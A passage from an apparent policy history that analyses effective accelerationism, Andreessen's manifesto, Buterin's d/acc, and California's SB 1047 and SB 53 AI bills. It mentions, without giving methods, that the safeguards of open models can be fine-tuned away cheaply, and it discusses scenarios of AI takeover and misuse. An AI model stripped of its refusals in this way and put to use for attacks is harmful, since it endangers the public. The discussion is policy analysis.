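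## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Yudkowsky's teenage belief that superhuman AI should arrive as soon as possible gained a name and a following in 2022. That May, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. The movement's name mocks effective altruism. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the movement attracted Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, among others. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, a company that designs AI chips.

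Verdon set out effective accelerationism in July 2022 with a co-founder who used the name bayeslord. Andreessen published the Techno-Optimist Manifesto in October 2023. Both texts recommend leaving AI to the market, but Verdon argues from physics and Andreessen from economics.

### From thermodynamics to the free market

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb more. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this tendency, because living things are good at capturing and using energy, and many copies of a living thing do it faster than one. They regard intelligence as a faster form of the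 same adaptation, because it lets an animal find resources by recognising patterns.

Jezos and bayeslord then extend the argument to societies. They describe states and companies as "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Under capitalism, these compete for resources, which tend to go to those most useful to civilisation, and the two writers conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence too. In their view, regulators cannot steer it well, because they see only part of a chaotic system and rely on models simple enough for people to understand. Jezos and bayeslord also cite a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, under which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They argue that regulation reduces variance and so slows progress, and that people should instead speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

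The physics supports much less than this. The fluctuation theorem they invoke compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. If the process produces entropy ΔS, it is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as its reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. That explains why broken eggs stay broken. It doesn't rank all futures by how much energy they use, because the likelihood of a future also depends on the route to it. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy far faster than the forest did, but that alone doesn't make the fire a more likely outcome.

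Jezos and bayeslord also change what they want to maximise. They first describe successful matter as converting free energy into entropy, but by the end they say that great civilisations convert it into "utility", a term from economics that has no meaning in thermodynamics. Without this change, they would have to recommend burning fuel for its own sake.

In July 2026, in an interview with the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu, Verdon proposed a more definite measure, the Kardashev scale. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses P watts scores (log₁₀P − 6)/10, so humanity, at about 20 trillion watts, scores roughly 0.73. Verdon prefers this to measuring pleasure and suffering, which he doesn't consider objective quantities in physics. He counts only energy used for a civilisation's upkeep and growth, but a police state and a free country that used the same power would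 still get the same score, which is a strange result for a movement that many libertarians have joined.

A reader commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the philosophical objection by imagining a doctor who declines to treat someone's mother for cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Few people would find that reason persuasive. This is David Hume's point that facts about what happens do not, by themselves, determine what anyone should do.

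Verdon usually replies that resistance is futile. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress," he said in 2026, adding that those who try will die out. But if nobody can stop progress, it doesn't need a movement to defend it, and Verdon plainly thinks his movement mattered. He said it had won the fight against over-regulating AI, at least for now. He also warned that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, an effect he calls "hyperstition". If beliefs can change the outcome that much, thermodynamics has not already determined it. Barlow's protest against the 1996 law had the same weakness.

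Verdon's slogan "Accelerate or die" works better as practical advice, since anyone who wants to survive has a reason to do what survival requires. But its force depends on what they want to survive. Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". When Hsu raised the case of people who want humans to stay in charge, Verdon replied that humans could stay as they are and fade out, change their genes quickly or merge with machines, and he was at peace with all of these. He gives people who object to humans fading out no reason to accelerate.

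The argument about variance is more serious, because it doesn't depend on the universe having a purpose. People do discover things by experimenting that planners miss. But Fisher's theorem describes a population in which the unfit die and the others carry on. That fits start-ups in San Francisco, but humanity has only one civilisation. Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would accept plenty of variance if they could reduce the risk of AI going very badly for humans. Verdon answered that eliminating variance would also eliminate the rare breakthroughs.

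That is true of some rules, but it doesn't deal with gambles that everybody shares. A civilisation might repeatedly take a bet with a 90% chance of tripling its wealth and a 10% chance of destroying the civilisation. Each bet would multiply its expected wealth by 2.7, but its chance of surviving twenty bets would be about 12%. Verdon compared accelerationists to investors who take calculated risks while others leave their money idle, but investors can usually afford to lose a stake, and sensible ones don't bet everything they own.

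### What Andreessen took from Hayek, Land and the 1990s

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) reached similar conclusions without appealing to thermodynamics. He argued that population growth and natural resources have limits, so lasting growth has to come from technology, and that free markets are the best way to organise it. He also argued that because AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, slowing it down is "a form of murder". Delay can lead to deaths, but Andreessen doesn't count the people who might die because a company released something too early.

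Andreessen listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he called a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. He also said that techno-optimism was not a political philosophy. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed. Meyer seems right, since the manifesto names statism, socialism and central planning as enemies.

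The manifesto's economics comes mostly from Friedrich Hayek. Andreessen's "Knowledge Problem" is the same argument about prices that More had used in the Extropians' creed. The argument is strong against planning an economy but much weaker against a safety rule. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that governments could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use without damaging competition.

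Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote in the 1990s about capitalism as a kind of runaway machine intelligence. Land also influenced e/acc. Jezos and bayeslord credit him in a footnote with viewing capitalism as a form of intelligence, and Verdon said in 2026, "I'm Landian". Land expected the machine to leave human beings behind and did not regret it, while Andreessen wrote that it "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, is closer to Land. Andreessen needs a reason to think the machine will keep serving people once it is cleverer than they are, but he mainly asserts that they will always be its masters.

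Andreessen has a personal link to the optimism of the 1990s. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular in 1993, and he then co-founded Netscape, which sold its successor. A few programmers had changed how people used the internet without asking a regulator for permission, although Andreessen worked on Mosaic at a federally funded supercomputing centre.

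The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", which suggests what Andreessen wanted readers to associate it with. The list includes George Gilder, co-author of the Magna Carta manifesto, Stewart Brand of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and two of the people who launched *Wired*, Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly. It also includes Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Barlow's absence fits the text, which defends free speech but doesn't discuss encryption or government surveillance. Andreessen mainly carried forward the market strand of cyberlibertarianism.

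The connection with the Extropians is looser. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian who had been on their mailing lists wrote that e/acc is really about "all the things we used to discuss" there, from nanotechnology to mind uploading. The name Extropic, which Verdon chose, also recalls them. These links suggest a shared audience and perhaps some affection, but Jezos and bayeslord name physicists, biologists and Land as their sources.

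### Who would hold the power

Verdon's best argument against safety policy does not depend on this philosophy. He and Hsu developed it together in the interview, arguing that if one country slows AI down, developers in another will carry on, and even a holdout as small as Singapore could win the race. A limit therefore has to cover the whole world. They think this requires a world government, and whoever ran it would control the most powerful technology in existence.

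Verdon thinks such a post would attract the wrong people. In his worst case, officials merge the leading laboratories with the state, persuade people that they are too irresponsible to have AI, and use a single dominant system to "engineer consent for anything". He thinks this could happen even if safety researchers are honest, because a system under central control fails completely when the wrong person controls it. He said he believes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a good person, but that someone worse could take over the company.

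Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave this fear a religious form in four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. He suggested that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would rise by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering "peace and safety" under a world government. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. Apart from the theology, Thiel's argument is the same as Verdon's, with more emphasis on how fear leads people to accept a tyrant. His warning applies to any alarm, true or false, so it can't help anyone judge whether AI is dangerous.

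The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a worldwide limit requires a world government. Countries have restricted nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals by treaty without forming one. Verdon rejects the nuclear comparison because AI is useful and bombs only destroy. He expects that if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would secretly continue. That worry is reasonable, since each could gain a lot by cheating, and a serious treaty would therefore need intrusive inspections. Inspectors with access to every large data centre would have considerable power, though less than a government that could conscript and tax.

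Safety researchers answer that a race also concentrates power. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can become an overwhelming one, and the winner may be a company or an army that no voter chose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the United States to win such a lead and then impose limits on China. Verdon shares some of this concern. He told Hsu that the greatest danger was a large gap in AI capabilities, and complained that OpenAI and xAI had no model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had gained that advantage by competing, without the help of a licensing law.

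Verdon's remedy for the gap is open source, which lets others catch up, though companies with far more chips would keep an advantage. Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so he expects the race to end badly for everyone, including the winner.

Safety researchers add that nobody can reverse an extinction. An accelerationist can fairly reply that a tyranny equipped with AI might be permanent too. The two sides disagree about which permanent disaster is more likely, and since neither has happened, both argue from models and analogies. E/acc's founders do not oppose all safety work. Bayeslord has called efforts to make AI reliable "valuable work", while hoping that the "apocalyptoids" lose.

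### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin thinks both disasters are plausible. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published the month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay is very harmful. He denied that a "techno-capital machine" automatically repairs the damage. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar power became cheap partly because people worried about the climate and paid for research. The people he thanked for comments included Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

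AI worried Buterin more than other inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and might kill them all. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of this at 5–10% on average. He also feared that people could use AI to make a dictatorship last. Dictators have always depended on subordinates who may refuse an order, but with AI to watch the population and robots for soldiers, he wrote, a few hundred people might rule a country indefinitely.

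The d in Buterin's alternative, d/acc, stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential development. His political argument is that free societies do best where defence is easy, and his favourite example is Switzerland. He reasons that where attack is easy, frightened people accept a protector who may never give up power.

*d/acc* (2025), his update, matches the technologies to the ways an AI might take over. He would counter an engineered plague with air filters, wastewater monitoring, cheap devices that detect airborne viruses, and vaccines that anyone may manufacture. He would counter hacking with secure hardware and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its designers specified. For manipulation, he favours prediction markets and Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X. He also hopes that brain-computer interfaces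 will eventually let people become part of a superintelligence instead of its pets.

Few accelerationists would object to any item on that list. Verdon says the remedy for harmful AI is better AI to strengthen computer networks and biological defences, and he expects competition to supply it. But Buterin thinks people have to choose defence deliberately, because the most profitable technology may not be the safest.

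The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said he was assuming decades of preparation when superintelligence might be a few years away. In 2025 he responded by proposing two kinds of regulation. He would first make users, and in some cases deployers and developers, legally liable for harm. He also suggested making the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable, to give them a reason to secure it. Liability appeals to many libertarian economists because it doesn't require officials to predict how the technology will develop. It would do little to prevent a catastrophe that left nobody to sue, or to restrain armies, which Buterin thinks are the most likely to cause one.

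If Vitalik Buterin became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would build a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival and exempt their own military. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware. In December 2025 he still preferred a "pause button" of this kind to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* (2025).

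This differs greatly from the cypherpunks' position. Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could halt most large-scale AI by refusing to sign. As a safeguard, Buterin would make it impossible to halt one party's AI without halting everyone's. That makes the power hard to use for favouritism, but the power is still very large. He regards both measures as stopgaps, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

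### Nielsen's doubts

Michael Nielsen (2023), a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, welcomed d/acc in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* as more sensible than either e/acc or "doomerism", then asked who would pay for it. He pointed out that safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they buy it, so markets supply too little. For example, the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

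Andreessen had used much the same fact to praise markets. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their inventions, and called the rest a form of philanthropy. That share may be enough to motivate work on a popular gadget but too little to motivate work on a vaccine against a disease that has not appeared yet. Buterin later proposed better ways to fund such work. In one, jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. This could distribute money more fairly, but someone would still have to provide it.

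Nielsen also doubted that people can sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. He was sceptical that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Buterin shared that doubt because he had found decentralisation hard to maintain while running Ethereum. Nielsen added that information industries are often winner-take-all, which is where Andreessen's claim that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels" looks weakest.

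Buterin had limited evidence that people prefer delay to central control. In nine social media polls, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. Nielsen observed that Buterin's followers are mostly people who like alternatives to state-run money, so the result is unsurprising.

Nielsen's main worry was about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be easy to make once someone learned how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, defence may never catch up, and he thought the only sensible policy would be to avoid discovering them. Neither d/acc nor e/acc offers a solution to this problem. Buterin's examples of environmental recovery all involve damage slow enough for people to notice and repair.

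### Where accelerationists left the 1990s behind

The accelerationists kept the 1990s argument against requiring prior approval. Verdon wants the First Amendment to cover "synthetic speech", which extends the claim that code is speech. He also wants a "Second Amendment for AI compute" so that citizens can own powerful machines. Jezos and bayeslord admired the idea of "network states", new jurisdictions that would compete for members as companies compete for customers.

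But they value freedom for a different reason. Barlow thought governments had no right to rule people who had not consented, whereas Jezos and bayeslord think freedom is useful because it produces variance, which speeds up growth. If a well-run autocracy captured more energy than a democracy, their theory would give them no reason to prefer the democracy. They would say the autocracy could not last because central control always adapts too slowly, but their case for freedom would then depend on that prediction, while Barlow's did not depend on any prediction.

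Their attitude to the American state has changed more visibly. Barlow counted the United States among the hostile governments. Andreessen wants America and its allies to be economically and militarily strong, and accelerationist investors now spend heavily on elections. Verdon said in 2026 that he was aligned with the Trump administration, whose AI policy he considered good so far. He once wanted no centralisation at all but now accepts a little, like that of a central bank that sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. However, he thinks no regulation is best until people understand the technology.

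In July 2026 Verdon also called for tariffs on the use of Chinese models. The cyberlibertarians of the 1990s opposed special taxes on internet commerce, and Barlow dismissed national borders online. To enforce such a tariff, officials would have to find out which models people run and where they came from. The tariff would also make some open-weight models more expensive, although Verdon recommends open source as the best protection against concentrated power.

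## California's SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

The general argument about permissionless innovation became a fight over one bill in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release, and to answer to the state's attorney general if they were careless. The legislature passed it in August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and a year after that he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

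### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost over $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train any model that existed in June 2024. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

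The bill required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Before release, the developer had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent such harms. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

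SB 1047 left developers to judge the risk of their models and allowed the attorney general to challenge that judgement in court. It did not require an official to approve a model in advance. The bill was therefore a compromise between licensing, which cyberlibertarians feared, and lawsuits after harm had occurred, which they preferred.

A developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety would have faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic obtained an amendment that stopped the attorney general from suing until a critical harm had happened or was imminent. But the final wording puts roughly that condition on penalties and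 not on injunctions, so a court might have been able to stop a reckless developer earlier.

### When a stranger modifies an open model

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and then publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and posts the result online. Someone else uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The attacker has committed a crime under existing law, and SB 1047 would have decided whether the company or the stranger was also liable.

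Under the first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the company would have been responsible for the modified model however much the stranger had changed it. The draft called any modified copy a "derivative model" and put nearly all the duties on the developer of the original. The stranger had hardly any, even after spending $50 million on retraining. Unless the company could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, including any that later modification might bring out, it needed safeguards to stop people from using derivatives to cause a critical harm. The safeguards only had to be reasonable, so liability wasn't automatic, but a company that publishes weights would struggle to show that it had any safeguards a stranger couldn't remove.

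That was hard to defend, and legislators revised it several times. By June, the bill shifted responsibility to the stranger if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the final amendments added the $10 million floor. At the prices the company in this example paid, a stranger would have had to spend about $22 million to become the legally responsible developer.

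Making a model dangerous costs far less. Brookings reported that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that 50 to 100 training examples, about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text), can change a model's behaviour, whereas leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee its model's safety against all fine-tuning below the threshold.

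In the most likely version of the example, the company would still have been the defendant under the final text. A court would have decided whether it took reasonable care, considering the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, and how its plan and compliance compared with those of similar developers. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $15 million, on top of damages. The amendments mainly protected the company against expensive modifications, which were never the main danger.

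The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a literal reading excludes the $2.50 modification. The company's lawyers would surely have raised this, but they might still have lost, because the bill also barred releasing an original model that posed an unreasonable risk of "materially enabling" a critical harm and required developers to test for the effects of later modification.

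Some of this liability may exist without any new law, since developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, argued that this duty is narrow in practice because contracts between developers and users often bar claims for purely economic losses. But a household that loses power in a blackout has no such contract with the developer.

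### Supporters, opponents and the EFF

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig supported it in a joint letter. Hinton and Bengio helped pioneer the neural networks behind modern AI, Russell is a computer scientist, and Lessig is one of the legal scholars whom Golumbia had classed as cyberlibertarians.

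Most large AI companies opposed the bill. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Meta had more at stake because it released its models as open weights. Its executive Rob Sherman complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology.

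Open-source developers outside the big companies were more conciliatory. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and said they were "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". But they objected that developers can't control what users do with a general-purpose tool. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared the bill would leave the technology in the hands of a few large companies.

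The Assembly committee's June list of opponents also includes the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade body for firms that supply roadwork safety equipment. It seems unlikely that either had strong opinions about fine-tuning. They probably joined because the California Chamber of Commerce was organising business opposition, so the length of the list is poor evidence that the opponents held cyberlibertarian views.

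Anthropic changed its position after legislators amended the bill, partly at its request. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

In March 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) registered its position on SB 1047 as "support if amended", and so did Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. The EFF called it good practice for developers to assess the risks of their systems, but it thought the bill's definitions were so vague that only the richest companies would know how to comply. It also thought that focusing on long-term catastrophes distracted legislators from harms AI was already causing.

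The EFF's most characteristic objection was to the rules for cloud companies that rent out computing power. The bill required these companies to record the identity and payment details of anyone buying enough to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. The EFF feared "troublesome government control" over lawful uses. The final text kept these rules but let a corporate customer give company contact details instead of naming an individual.

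The EFF instead asked legislators to concentrate on CalCompute and fund it fully, so that a public cluster could compete with the large companies. This request would have surprised cyberlibertarians of the market strand. In its letter, the EFF did not mention the First Amendment or argue that publishing model weights is speech. The ACLU does not appear on the June register.

### Objections that came from the 1990s

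Opponents most often argued that the law should punish harmful conduct and leave tools alone. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that creating bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face compared a model to a word processor, whose developer can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

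SB 1047 would not have covered the ransom note, because it excluded harms that a model didn't cause or materially enable, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second exclusion is a rough version of the marginal-risk test. The Mustang is a poor example, because federal law makes carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards before selling them. SB 1047 asked for something similar, but this is harder for AI developers because engineers know how to crash-test a car and have no settled way to test a model for every dangerous ability.

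The EFF borrowed a better version of the argument from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious website, so a model that never sees the website would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails. Safety in that case depends on how people use the output. The argument is less persuasive for a model that can design a pathogen, because much of the danger lies in the output itself.

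Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill might violate the First Amendment because programming languages are protected expression. The rulings that code is speech came from lower federal courts. SB 1047 did restrict publication, since it banned the release of weights that posed an unreasonable risk. Unlike the encryption export rules of the 1990s, it did not require a government licence to publish, so it would have been easier to defend. Because of the veto, no court considered the question. Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional objection was mainly that California would be burdening interstate commerce.

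Many opponents also said that the bill would crush small developers. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anybody who modified a covered model in any way would be "subject to the law". That was wrong, because the duties fell on "developers", and only people who trained or fine-tuned a model above the threshold counted as developers. The firm also said that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and these models had used the computation in their original training. The firm was right that the fine-tuning clause had no minimum cost in early August, and legislators then added one.

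The more serious worry was an indirect effect on the small companies, universities and hobbyists that build on models larger companies give away. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents feared Meta would close its models to limit its liability. The $100 million threshold would not have protected small developers from this, since they would have lost access to the models without ever coming under the law. Nobody could show how likely this was, and Meta had an interest in making the threat sound credible.

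There is direct evidence that some of these arguments came from the earlier debates. Andreessen Horowitz compared the thresholds to the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", whose limits would now cover smartphones. The comparison holds for a limit set only in operations, like the one in the first draft, but not for the later limit on training cost. As computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations eventually costs less than $100 million and is no longer covered.

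Some of the people involved had also taken part in the technology debates of the 1990s. Adam Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market group whose *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected to precautionary regulation and to liability for other people's misuse. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had co-sponsored a 1990s bill to relax encryption export controls, wrote to Wiener with concerns about open-source software and companies leaving the state. She told him she rarely gave the legislature her views on state bills.

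### Objections particular to AI

A developer cannot know what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition said early drafts therefore created a "catch-22" by requiring developers to declare a model safe before training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the draft only required developers to determine whether they could make that declaration. Those who couldn't were free to proceed with more precautions. The Senate committee read the text correctly, but the Assembly committee found the arrangement confusing and removed it in June.

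The requirement for a "kill switch" alarmed open-source developers most, since they can't switch off downloaded copies. In June the Assembly committee prematurely assured them that they could "rest easy". Its amendments limited the duty to modified versions that the developer controlled, but set no such limit for "a covered model". Li's warning that the requirement would kill open source was based on a reasonable reading of this unclear wording. The final text removed the ambiguity by limiting the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

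Other claims were false. Y Combinator promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill did include a penalty of perjury, but perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The EFF made a milder version of the same error when it wrote of criminal penalties for failing to predict the future. Researchers at Caltech objected that developers would have to do the impossible and guarantee safety, but the bill at that time required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Legislators gave way on both points, removing the penalty of perjury and replacing reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a familiar legal standard but probably a less demanding one.

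The complaint about vagueness was fairer, and legislators only partly addressed it. The EFF had asked who would decide which other threats were "of comparable severity" to the listed ones. Legislators kept that catch-all category in the final text, and a developer would have learned from a court what it covered.

The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) from NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, dismissed the harms the bill targeted as "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model it covered to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it would be true before the first such attack even if one were likely. The lack of past attacks is a better reason to ask for better evidence, such as tests of what models can do, than to wait.

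### The veto and the expert report

Newsom did not accept NetChoice's argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a law for California alone might well be justified. He said he vetoed the bill because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of the risks they posed. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

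Newsom didn't mention open source, start-ups or free speech in his veto message. His objection that the bill left out dangerous small models even conflicts with the campaign on behalf of small developers, because a law that covered those models would reach many more of these developers. His objection that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings is close to the old demand to regulate uses. The bill's opponents may still have persuaded him in ways he didn't put in writing.

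Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Li became one of its three leaders. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check them, and that the law protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents. It treated computation as a useful first filter but not a sufficient measure of risk. It also concluded from the history of the internet, as Barlow would not have, that early design choices, including weak security, can be very hard to reverse.

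The experts also addressed the charge that the dangers were theoretical. They wrote that, since their draft in March 2025, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted this passage in support of his new bill.

### SB 53

SB 53 adopted much of the report's advice, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and mostly leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

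| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning above a lower threshold | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a redacted public copy | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban, but a public report at release |
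| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks and records | No requirement |
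| Whistleblowers and CalCompute | Both included | Both included |

Despite the reason he had given for his veto, Newsom signed a law that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, which focuses it even more on the largest companies than SB 1047 was. The important change was in the companies' duties. In the power grid example, SB 53 would not make the company liable for what the stranger did with its weights. The state could fine the company for lying about its safety practices or breaking its own published plan, but a $1 million fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

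SB 53 kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers, though amendments later removed contractors from it. The companies had said little about the protection in 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, without the hesitation it had shown in 2024, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association softened their position from opposition to "oppose unless amended", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed both bills. Andreessen Horowitz saw some merit in the law's treatment of start-ups but still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. The firm held to this objection even though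 SB 53 lacked SB 1047's liability, audit and shutdown provisions, so its opposition to regulating tools was about more than the burdens of one bill. It has since pressed Congress to override state laws of this kind.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first year has produced little public evidence about whether it makes AI safer. Anthropic had published its plan the month before, and outsiders can now compare what companies promise with what they do. But the companies send their incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state confidentially, and the first anonymised public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, which is only weak evidence against the warnings that regulation would drive AI companies out of California, because most of those warnings were about the much stricter bill that Newsom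 vetoed.

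## Blocking state AI laws, and the internet policy of 1997

Technology companies and investors who disliked California's bills also feared that other states would pass different ones. Congress can stop this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters of preemption for AI argue that the federal government did something similar for the internet in the 1990s, with excellent results. While Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent for overruling California.

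### What Washington did for the internet

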